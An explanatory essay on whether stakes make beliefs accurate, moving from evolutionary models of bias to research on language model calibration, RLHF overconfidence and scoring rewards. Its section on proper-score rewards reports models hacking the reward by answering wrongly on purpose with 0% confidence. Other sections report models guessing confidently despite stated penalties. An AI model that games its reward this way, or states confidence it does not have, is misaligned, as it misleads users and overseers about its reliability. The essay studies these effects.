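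In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) credit Sandroni with showing that incomplete markets still favor traders with correct beliefs if those traders value money as Kelly's gambler does. Whether markets select for accurate beliefs therefore depends on what people can bet on, how much they save and how they feel about risk. Real markets aren't complete, and people differ in all these ways, so a trader's survival is limited evidence that her beliefs are accurate.

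### It pays to run away from sticks

Natural selection acts on the results of behavior, and the most successful behavior may produce many errors. Suppose an animal hears 100 rustles in the grass, 10 from snakes and 90 from sticks. Running from a stick uses 1 unit of energy, and failing to run from a snake does as much harm as losing 50 units.

| Animal | Snakes missed | Sticks it runs from | Total errors | Total cost |
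|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never runs | 10 | 0 | 10 | 500 |
| Judges 9 in 10 of each correctly | 1 | 9 | 10 | 59 |
| Jumpy | 0 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Always runs | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The jumpy animal makes more than four times as many errors as the careful one and still loses less. The physician Randolph Nesse called this the *smoke-detector principle*. People put up with a detector that goes off when they burn toast because one that failed to go off during a fire would be far worse.

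Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, use snakes and sticks to explain *error management theory*, which holds that when one kind of mistake has consistently done more harm than another, evolution should favor minds that lean toward the less harmful one. If missing a snake is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, an animal should run even when the noise is five times as typical of a stick as of a snake. The theory would explain some odd habits of perception. In experiments by John Neuhoff, for example, people judged sounds that were growing louder to be closer than equally distant sounds that were fading. This bias would be useful because it is better to be ready too early for something approaching than too late.

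Selection can favor either overestimating or underestimating a danger. If snakes were common but nearly harmless, an animal that often ignored them would do best. Haselton and Nettle suggest that people are "paranoid" about some things and optimistic about others because which mistake is more harmful differs from case to case.

### Biased action or biased belief?

An animal can run from sticks without overestimating the chance of a snake. It should run whenever that chance is above $1/(1+50)$, or about 2%, by the same rule that decides when to take an umbrella. Suppose it gives a certain kind of rustle a 3% chance of being a snake, and 3 out of 100 such rustles are snakes. Its credence is calibrated, and it should run every time even though the other 97 rustles are sticks.

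The main reply to error management theory is that behavior that looks biased can come from accurate beliefs. McKay and Efferson's *The Subtleties of Error Management* (2010) illustrates this with a film star in a singles bar. Suppose he minds missed opportunities so much more than slaps in the face that he will approach any woman with at least a 1% chance of being interested. If he knows that 2% of women are interested, he will approach all of them and get slapped 98% of the time, which makes him look deluded even though he knows the odds exactly.

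Behavior alone therefore can't show whether a belief is biased. An animal that runs from sticks might be overestimating the chance of a snake or the harm a bite would do, or it might be right about both. Haselton and Nettle make the evidence harder to interpret by defining adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". Under that definition, the film star counts as believing that every woman he meets is interested.

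McKay and Efferson argue that evolution favors a biased credence only if something prevents the animal from combining an accurate credence with a suitable threshold for acting. Suppose its nervous system lets it run only when it is more than 50% sure of danger. A mutation that turned a 3% credence in a snake into a 60% one would then save its life. But the animal may need the same credence for other decisions, such as whether to risk taking the path to water, and the inflated figure could do harm there. The Brier score rewards honesty because it covers decisions with every threshold. Similarly, the more kinds of decision a belief guides, the more harm we should expect from bending it to suit one of them.

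Neuhoff's listeners may be an example of such a constraint. They seem to have misjudged the distance itself, not just been ready to dodge. Perhaps a system that must react within a fraction of a second doesn't have time to estimate the distance accurately and then apply a cautious threshold, but the experiments don't establish that this is the reason.

The same reply applies to many gambles that look irrational. Johnson et al. (2013) describe growing evidence that biases are adaptive solutions to problems in our evolutionary past, and point out that risky choices can be better when starvation threatens. A bird that needs 10 seeds to survive the night should prefer a 30% chance of 12 seeds to a certain 8, and it can make that choice without overestimating its chances.

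### Why overconfidence can spread

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) describes a model in which evolution appears to favor false beliefs themselves. Two animals each decide whether to claim a prize worth $r$. If only one claims it, that animal gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses $c$, and the stronger one wins the prize. Each animal claims the prize if it thinks it is stronger than its rival, but it perceives its rival's strength with some error. An overconfident animal also overestimates its own strength by a fixed amount.

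The effect is easiest to see with closely matched rivals. Suppose each animal is equally likely to be the stronger, and that an unbiased animal overestimates its rival half the time and underestimates it the other half, so it claims the prize half the time. An overconfident animal always claims it, and an underconfident one never does. The table shows how each type does, on average, against an unbiased rival when the prize is worth 10.

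| | A fight costs 4 | A fight costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 5.5 | −12.5 |
| Unbiased | 2.75 | −6.25 |
| Underconfident | 0 | 0 |

When fights do little harm, the overconfident animal gains because half of its rivals back down and leave it the whole prize of 10. The rest fight, and it gains an average of 1 from each fight because it wins half of them. As its descendants spread, fewer rivals back down. Once every animal claims every prize, they gain an average of only 1 each, compared with 2.75 when all were unbiased. An animal that became modest would do even worse, so the population stays overconfident. Here a type's fitness depends on what the others are doing, and the parallel with simple Bayesian learning no longer holds.

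Johnson and Fowler solved the full model, in which rivals also differ in strength. The outcome depends on the ratio of the prize's value to the harm from a fight. When errors in judging the rival have a fixed size, a population in which everyone is overconfident is the only stable outcome if the ratio is above 1.5. Below a third, the population becomes underconfident, and in between there can be a mixture of the two. When the errors follow a bell curve, selection favors overconfidence above a ratio of about 0.7 and underconfidence below it. Unbiased animals are stable only at the exact point where the pressures toward overconfidence and underconfidence balance. The harder it is to judge a rival, the larger the favored bias.

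The model leaves out bluffing, since no animal can see how confident another is. That makes the result more striking, but McKay and Efferson's reply still seems to apply. Johnson and Fowler's animals must claim the prize whenever they think they are stronger, whatever it is worth. In the example where fights do little harm, an animal that knew it had a 50% chance of winning could work out that claiming the prize was worthwhile, and it would earn the same 5.5 as the overconfident one. Johnson and Fowler acknowledge that their animals behave *as if* they were making such a calculation, but argue that a simple bias could take less effort and evolve more easily. This may be true, but then the advantage comes from saving effort, and an animal that could make the calculation would not need the false belief.

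### Are false beliefs ever useful?

In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett reviewed kinds of false belief that might be adaptive. Johnson and Fowler report that McKay and Dennett found a compelling case for only one kind, *positive illusions*, such as an exaggerated view of one's own abilities or of one's control over events.

Positive illusions are a promising candidate because a belief about oneself can have effects that don't depend on how one chooses to act on it. An athlete who overrates her chances may improve them by training harder and persisting longer. If rivals can see her confidence in her face, it may also intimidate them, whereas an accurate belief combined with a bold threshold for acting would not. Johnson and Fowler quote the biologist Robert Trivers's suggestion that people hide the truth from themselves in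 order "to hide it more deeply from others".

False beliefs might also help a group. In the computer model in *Evolving useful delusions* (2014), agents can come to misperceive what they would gain by exploiting their neighbors, and they cooperate as a result. An agent that saw the true payoffs could gain in the short term by exploiting the others. But the model shows only that this could happen. People can also cooperate while knowing what they would gain by cheating.

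None of these proposals requires false beliefs about snakes, rainfall or the price of wheat. If a belief affects the believer only by guiding decisions, a calibrated credence with the right threshold for acting does at least as well as a distorted one. The exceptions are mainly beliefs about oneself, which are often overconfident.

### Does fitness beat truth?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman goes much further. He compares perception to the icons on a computer screen, which are useful because they hide what is going on inside. In 2021, Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues published a theorem called "fitness beats truth". *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (Worden, 2024) describes it as a contest between two animals, one that uses its senses to work out the most likely state of the world and one that uses them only to get the highest payoff. In this contest, the second animal always drives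 the first to extinction.

Suppose an animal must choose between two valleys. Given what it can see, each valley has a 60% chance of being in one state and a 40% chance of being in another.

| | Food in the likelier state (60%) | Food in the other state (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| North valley | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| South valley | 3 | 1 | 2.2 |

The truth-seeking animal assumes that each valley is in its more likely state. It compares payoffs of 0 and 3, goes south and gets 2.2 on average. The payoff-seeking animal compares the average payoffs, goes north and gets 4.

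But the losing strategy is poorly calibrated, because it acts as if it were certain about each valley when it has only a 60% chance of being right. The winner needs the accurate figures of 60% and 40% to calculate the averages, and according to *n Walks in the Fictional Woods* (2023), the payoff-seeking strategy in the theorem does use Bayesian estimation. The loser in this example fails because it ignores uncertainty, so the theorem is no evidence that evolution favors poor calibration. Worden reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that the fittest possible animal acts as if it were solving an equation that closely resembles Bayes's theorem, so that "fitness needs truth".

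*On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) also criticizes the theorem, arguing that its basic result is circular because it amounts to saying that evolution favors whatever improves fitness, and that the result gives no guidance on how an animal could find the features that matter.

Hoffman's camp does have a point about how much of the world an animal needs to see. In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) examined every possible way of perceiving a world with four equally likely states. Their main example can be recast with berries that are large or small and edible or poisonous. One animal can tell edible berries from poisonous ones but can't judge size. Another can judge size but can tell edible from poisonous only among large berries. The second animal gets more information, an average of 1.5 bits per berry compared with 1 bit, but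 it judges edibility correctly only 75% of the time, while the first is always right.

Neither animal believes anything false. The first does better because it makes the distinction that matters, and Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues show that adding further distinctions can never reduce the best payoff available unless making them takes resources. The ranking reverses if the animals also have to judge size. The first can only guess at size, so it averages 75% over the two tasks, while the second averages 87.5%. Selection for a narrow purpose can therefore limit what an animal perceives and forms beliefs about, but those beliefs may still be well calibrated.

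### What a burned learner never finds out

Individuals also learn from consequences during their own lives, but a stake can interfere with this feedback because a learner who gets hurt tends to stay away and doesn't see what would have happened next time. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect* and offered it as an alternative explanation for why people and organizations seem to dislike risk and change. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell explains that someone who overestimates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, while someone who underestimates it avoids it and doesn't.

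Suppose a bush has berries on 70% of days, and a bird wastes energy whenever it visits and finds none. The bird keeps returning until its bad visits outnumber its good ones, then never returns. Out of 100 such birds, about 43 will eventually give up, 30 of them after a single visit. The comparison group is 100 observers who watch the bush from a distance every day.

| | Think the bush is usually empty | Think it has berries about 70% of the time |
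|---|---|---|
| 100 birds, in the long run | 43 | 57 |
| 100 observers, in the long run | 0 | 100 |

The observers lose nothing when the bush is empty, and all of them reach the right answer if they keep watching. The birds' lasting errors are all underestimates. If the bush had berries on only 30% of days, every bird would eventually give up, so none would go on overrating it. A similar gap in the evidence misled the doctors who didn't X-ray all their pneumonia patients.

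A bird that gives up on a bush after one empty visit can still be well calibrated, though. Suppose the percentage of days on which a bush has berries is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Bushes that are empty on the first visit will then have berries on a third of later days, on average. A bird that gives each of these bushes a one-third chance will be well calibrated over many bushes, but it will lack resolution because it never learns which of them are good. A bird that instead gives them all a chance of zero will be wrong, and it won't find out because it never goes back.

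Denrell shows that beliefs can become biased even when learners only sample an option less often after a bad experience, rather than avoiding it completely. On his research page, he applies the idea to discrimination and to bias in favor of one's own group. A manager who has one bad experience with an employee from a certain town might stop hiring people from that town, and would then meet nobody from there who could change her mind.

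The greater the possible harm, the less experience a sensible learner will risk collecting. Suppose a deer should run from a rustle whenever the chance that a wolf caused it is above 2%. The deer will run whether it believes wolves cause 50% of rustles or 5%, and running away prevents it from finding out which figure is closer to the truth. Deer with either belief behave the same way, so natural selection won't favor one belief over the other.

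## How training rewards change a language model's confidence

Researchers can retrain a language model with a different penalty for wrong answers and keep everything else the same, whereas biologists can't rerun evolution with a different penalty for failing to notice a snake. Researchers can also measure the model's confidence after each training stage to see which stage changed it.

### Why predicting text produces calibration

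Pretraining uses the log score, a proper scoring rule, so it pushes the probability of each token toward how often that token comes next. It is less obvious why this should calibrate a model's confidence in its answers, since "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation for why pretraining produces calibrated models. Suppose that on certain questions a model assigns 70% probability to its top answer, counting all phrasings, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the 70% to 60% and spreading the difference across the other answers would improve the log score by about 0.02 per question. Pretraining makes a very long series of adjustments to improve this score, so it should already have made one this easy. They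 prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would improve its score.

The argument works only if the model can make the adjustment. It writes one token at a time, so it has to start making "Paris" less likely with its first token. That requires some internal estimate of how likely it is to end up answering "Paris", which is plausible for capital cities but much less so for a long math problem, where the answer depends on steps the model hasn't written yet. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected *base models*, which have had only pretraining, to be calibrated when they answer directly. They didn't expect calibration when a model reasons first, or after training with a different kind of score.

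More than 650 evaluations largely supported this. The researchers asked each question 50 times, grouped the replies by meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. When they wrote out their reasoning on grade-school math problems, they became underconfident. The most common answer was nearly always right, but it came up in well under 100% of attempts.

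Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had already found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when they could see lettered options and only had to choose a letter. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. Calibration also improved with model size. Nakkiran and colleagues didn't find this, and the results perhaps differ because small models lack the skill of choosing a letter.

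Nothing in this explanation depends on whether the people who wrote the training text had anything to lose.

A calibrated model can still produce many falsehoods. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it should give each date a probability of about 1 in 365. That is well calibrated, but the model has to write a date, and whichever one it picks will almost certainly be wrong. The reader sees a date stated confidently, without the low probability the model gave it. Kalai and colleagues show that models would make such errors even if the training text contained none. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

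### What later training does to confidence

After pretraining, developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions become the reward. The feedback is people's opinion of an answer, not information about whether it turned out to be right.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is a much-cited early source on how post-training affects a language model's confidence. It reports that post-training made GPT-4 more factual, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it as evidence that post-training hurts calibration even when accuracy improves.

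*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six newer models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, before and after post-training. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but the average expected calibration error (ECE) of the probabilities the models gave to the lettered options also rose, from 0.06 to 0.22. The table shows three of the six models, along with the percentages they stated when asked how likely each option was to be right.

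| Model | ECE of option probabilities, before → after | ECE of stated percentages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.17 → 0.41 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.40 → 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.71 |

The stated percentages were poorly calibrated from the start. Pretraining calibrates the probabilities a model uses to choose its words, but that doesn't make the model good at reporting those probabilities.

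Post-training has several parts, and this comparison doesn't show which one worsened calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model, Mistral 7B: the base model, a version that had also learned to imitate example conversations, and a version then trained further on pairs of answers labeled better and worse. The first two, both trained with the log score, were better calibrated than the third. This suggests that changing the score harms calibration more than learning to chat does, though the evidence comes from only one family of models.

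Rewards could inflate confidence in at least two ways. One is that raters like answers that sound sure. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work that found this bias in the models that predict people's preferences, whether or not the answer was correct. A chatbot trained this way is much like a television forecaster whose viewers dislike unannounced rain, because the reward depends on what the audience wants to hear.

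Rewarding correct answers can distort a model's confidence even if the grader is always right. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being correct and answer B has a 40% chance. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time will be right on $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of attempts. If it always gives A, it will be right on 60%. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability of answering A toward 100%, just as a forecaster scored by absolute error does best by saying 100% whenever rain is more likely than not. That probability then no longer indicates how likely A is to be correct.

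Sometimes the damage is easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked miscalibrated, but that changing the *temperature*, a setting that flattens or sharpens all the probabilities, made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. For example, when there are two possible answers, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1 and a 90% probability falls to 75%. This correction can't add information about which answers are right, so the models must have kept that information. RLHF had spoiled their calibration without destroying their resolution.

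Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models' stated confidence in an answer was on average about 18 percentage points higher when the conversation presented the answer as the model's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. This habit may come from training conversations in which assistants stand by what they have said.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess might gain a point and can't lose any. Of the ten influential tests they examined, only one gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit is minimal.

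The results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 difficult factual questions, illustrate the problem. The last column shows the score each model would get if a wrong answer lost 1 point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with penalty, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini makes almost four times as many errors. Its higher rank doesn't seem to reflect greater knowledge, since GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2% when the instructions encouraged guessing.

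The same grading can discourage developers from fixing the problem. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy in which a model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer who chose between the two versions by accuracy would reject the one with far fewer errors. Selection among models can therefore reward guessing even if training doesn't.

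This argument explains why models answer when they should decline, but not why they would claim to be 95% sure of a guess. A model graded only on whether its answer is right could guess and add "I'm only 5% sure" without losing any points. Since this grading does nothing to keep the stated confidence accurate, it suggests making the reward depend on that confidence too.

### Adding a Brier score to the reward

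Damani and colleagues did this with a reward of

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the model's stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one earns −0.81 at 90% confidence, but only −0.01 at 10%.

If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out to

$$p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The second term is zero when the stated confidence matches the true probability, so accurate confidence increases the reward. The first term grows with $p$, so giving the answer most likely to be right also increases it. Damani and colleagues prove both properties. A model with this incentive shouldn't have to sacrifice accuracy for calibration.

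They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. They sometimes removed the necessary paragraphs to give the model good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets, including trivia, science and math. The ECE figures are for stated confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, ECE |
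|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR (correctness only) | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The RLVR model seems to have become almost uniformly certain of its answers. Its ECE matches the share of questions it got wrong, 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other tasks, and a model that gave 100% confidence every time would get the same figures. Its Brier scores fit this pattern too, and its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, its ECE fell because it got more questions right. On the other tasks its accuracy barely changed, so the added certainty made its calibration worse.

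The Brier term also improved resolution. On HotpotQA, the model trained with it stated higher confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the RLVR model.

Damani and colleagues had also asked the model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a number, which could have improved calibration by itself. But most of the improvement came from the reward. Without the analysis, the model's ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, while the RLVR model's ECE fell only to 0.34 when they asked it for the same analysis.

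One of their comparisons is directly relevant to whether a judge has to bear the consequences of its own errors. They trained a separate model to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right, using a record of its past answers and the log score. This second model achieved an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tasks, not far behind the model trained with the Brier reward. The model giving the answers was never penalized for overconfidence, but a record of its successes and failures was enough to attach fairly good probabilities to its answers, though doing so required running a second model.

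Later experiments support the improvement in calibration, but they also found a loss of accuracy. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the comparison with three models. On math problems, adding the Brier term to the reward lowered the ECE of a Llama-based model from 0.35 to 0.29, but its accuracy fell from 59.5% to 52.1%. Accuracy fell much less for the other two models. Lee and Lee were testing a rival method, so they had less reason to get the best results from this one. Still, the theorem describes which behavior earns the most reward, and a real training run may not find that behavior.

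### When a proper score pays for wrong answers

Under a proper score, a model does best by stating its honest probability that a *given* answer is correct. But a language model also chooses the answer, and the easiest way for it to be calibrated is to give one that is certainly wrong. If it writes nonsense and states 0% confidence, it gets a perfect Brier score. Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*.

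Giving 1 point for a right answer doesn't always prevent it. The table shows the expected reward for a model that gives its best answer and states its confidence accurately, under three versions of the reward.

| Chance the best answer is right | Brier term counted once | Brier term counted twice | Log score instead | Wrong on purpose, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | 0 |
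| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0 |

When the Brier term has double weight, the model earns more reward on average by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. With the log score, the cutoff is about 65%.

Tan and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters under each version. These are its accuracies on a modified HotpotQA:

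| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Plus Brier term, once | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Plus Brier term, twice | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The proportional losses were biggest on hard questions, as one would expect if the model was giving up where it was least likely to succeed. In some cases it answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. When Tan and colleagues rewarded only calibration and not correct answers, accuracy fell almost to zero.

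Hacking didn't appear in every case where it would have increased the reward. Doubling the weight of the Brier term ruined accuracy on one set of math problems but hardly affected it on another. Tan and colleagues leave open why the results differed.

They also prove a simple test for whether a proper reward is safe, meaning that the model never gains by answering wrong on purpose. A reward passes if, when the model states almost no confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. With the Brier term counted once, both earn 0 at zero confidence, so the reward passes. Counted twice, a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so it fails. The log score also fails, because a right answer with zero confidence earns minus infinity. Developers can still use the log score if they give it about a fifth of the weight and don't allow stated confidence below about 0.5%. Adding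 up exam scores over many confidence thresholds also gives a safe reward.

Doubling the penalty for miscalibration left the honest probability for each answer unchanged, but it made many answers not worth attempting. This complicates the view that calibration improves when more depends on it. A model that hacks its reward by attempting only trivially easy questions can be perfectly calibrated but useless.

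### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

A simpler approach is to leave stated confidence out of the reward and score wrong answers below no answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. With $\lambda = 10$, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the model's confidence is above about 91%.

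They trained separate copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on competition math problems, with a different penalty for each.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% | 93% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

The small penalty removed nearly half of the errors and only one percentage point of right answers, so the model was mostly declining questions it would have answered wrongly. With the large penalty, the model gave up about three right answers for every error it avoided. That is a good trade if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but a poor one for a student checking homework.

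In a more controlled experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues trained a smaller model on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty for wrong answers, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never declined to answer. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 brought wrong answers below 2%. The models trained with these penalties declined about 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones, so they had learned to distinguish easier puzzles from harder ones.

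When Mohamadi and colleagues trained the model with a penalty of 20, it stopped answering altogether, even though answering some puzzles would have earned more points. The model they had trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 points per puzzle when scored with a penalty of 20, while the model that never answered got zero.

This was probably a version of the hot stove effect. A model that always declines gets the same zero on every attempt, so the training algorithm has no successes to reinforce and the model can't learn that the easy puzzles are safe to try. The model with a penalty of 10 nearly ended up the same way. Early in training it declined 97% of the easy puzzles, but by the end it declined only about 10%, presumably because it had kept trying a few. So a bigger loss can make a learner worse by cutting off its feedback, even if the learner feels nothing.

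The penalty isn't essential, because a reward for declining to answer can replace it. Algorithms of the kind used in these experiments compare each answer's reward with the average for the model's other attempts at the same question, so adding the same amount to every reward has no effect. If the algorithm treats a loss the same as a missed gain, having something to lose probably isn't what improves the model. People, by contrast, reacted differently to gains and losses in the striped-patch experiments.

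Penalty training teaches a model when not to answer, but a user who reads one of its answers still can't tell whether the chance of an error is 8% or 0.1%. This is another limitation that the Brier reward doesn't have.

### Training on real forecasts

Math problems have known answers, but a forecaster has to learn from events that could have gone either way. Tan and colleagues mention forecasting as a use for stated confidence and cite Turtel and colleagues (2025), who applied reinforcement learning to forecasts scored against what happened. Much as in a weather forecaster's training, the model states a probability, the event happens or doesn't, and the score is used to adjust the model.

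Training on forecasting questions is in one respect safer than training on exam questions. If the question is whether a bill will pass by June, the model can't improve its score by switching to an easier question. The plain Brier score therefore doesn't reward deliberate failure, so training doesn't need a separate reward for correctness.

But chance creates a different problem. GRPO, a common training algorithm, collects several attempts at each question and divides the differences in their rewards by the spread of those rewards. Suppose the chance of rain is 70% and the model makes two forecasts, 70% and 90%. The table shows how much better the 90% forecast does than the 70% one.

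| | If it rains | If it stays dry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward | +0.08 | −0.32 | −0.04 |
| After rescaling to equal size | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

On the Brier score, the overconfident forecast loses on average because its rare failures bring large penalties. Rescaling makes a large loss count the same as a small gain, so only the number of wins matters and the overconfident forecast comes out ahead. Tan and colleagues left out this rescaling in their experiments, and they cite a 2025 paper by Bereket and Leskovec subtitled "GRPO Induces Overconfidence for Stochastic Outcomes". A proper score alone therefore doesn't guarantee an incentive for honesty, since the algorithm can distort the score before it reaches the model. Similarly, when people compete in a winner-takes-all contest, an exaggerated forecast can be the best way to win.

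### How often do models guess?

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests their factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got a record 57% of the questions right but gave wrong answers to nearly nine in ten of the rest, according to the website Live in the Future. That is about 38 wrong answers and 5 refusals in every 100 questions.

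On SimpleQA, the results of Kalai and colleagues imply that the same rate is about 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini, although the two models' knowledge seems about equal.

Neither model has anything obvious to lose by being wrong, so a model can evidently learn to decline without having a stake. The gap most likely comes from differences in training. In Mohamadi and colleagues' math experiment, changing only the penalty lowered the rate from nearly 100% to about 7% in copies of one model. But we can't tell from the two models' rates what OpenAI rewarded.

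Hallucination rates also don't show which model is best calibrated. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, is 80% sure of each answer and gets 80 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it didn't decline any of the other 20. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. A lower rate also doesn't always mean fewer errors. Out of 100 questions, a model that gets 80 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10 has a rate of 50%, while one that gets 40 right, gets 12 wrong and declines 48 has a rate of 20%.

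Low calibration error does not show that a model's answers are accurate. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could give only false answers and still have no calibration error, as long as it always stated 0% confidence. To find out whether GPT-5-mini has better judgment than o4-mini or is just more cautious, a tester would have to collect an answer and a stated probability for every question, including those the model would otherwise decline to answer. The tester would also have to report resolution (how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones) alongside calibration.

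## Do stated penalties or real losses change a model that is not retrained?

In the training experiments, a penalty for wrong answers worked by changing the model's parameters. Most people who use a language model can't change its parameters, but they can tell it in the prompt that wrong answers will lose points, or connect it to a trading account with real money. In both cases the parameters stay fixed, so the consequence can affect the model only through the text it reads. If the model loses \$1,000 and never reads about it, the loss won't change its behavior.

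### Penalties of up to 100 points

Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 frontier models on grade-school math, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. They told each model the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 1 to 100 points, allowed it to decline, and asked it to get the highest expected score. With a 100-point penalty, answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than 99% sure.

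The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time, and the size of the penalty made almost no difference. A model that answers 100 questions and gets 90 right scores 80 points if each error loses 1 point. If each error loses 100 points, it scores −910, which is worse than the zero it would get by never answering.

The models may have ignored the penalty, or they may have been so overconfident that they judged nearly every answer worth the risk. Asking the models how sure they are helps distinguish these explanations. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models. The table shows three of them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, with penalties of 10 points or more. At those penalties, a model should be at least 91% sure before it answers.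 The scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty, and never answering scores zero.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit its stated confidence | Score | Score if a program applies the cutoff to its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |

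GPT-5-nano usually answered even when its stated confidence was far too low to justify answering, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer had almost no effect.

Overconfidence was still a big part of the problem. Applying the cutoff afterwards improved all ten models' scores, but each still scored worse than it would have by never answering. Their expected calibration errors on these questions ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, so even a model that followed its stated confidence perfectly would have answered too often.

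Wang and colleagues also found that stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty rose. This is how an honest judge should behave, because a bigger penalty should change only how confident the judge must be to answer, but they treat it as another failure to take the penalty into account.

### Frontier models that did respond

Kalai and colleagues got a different result in February 2026, when they gave four frontier models the factual questions in SimpleQA and stated the confidence threshold in the prompt. In all cases but one, the models abstained more when the threshold was higher.

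Just telling the models about a 1-point penalty improved their scores. The table gives points per 100 questions when a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.

| Model | Not told about the scoring | Told about it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 |
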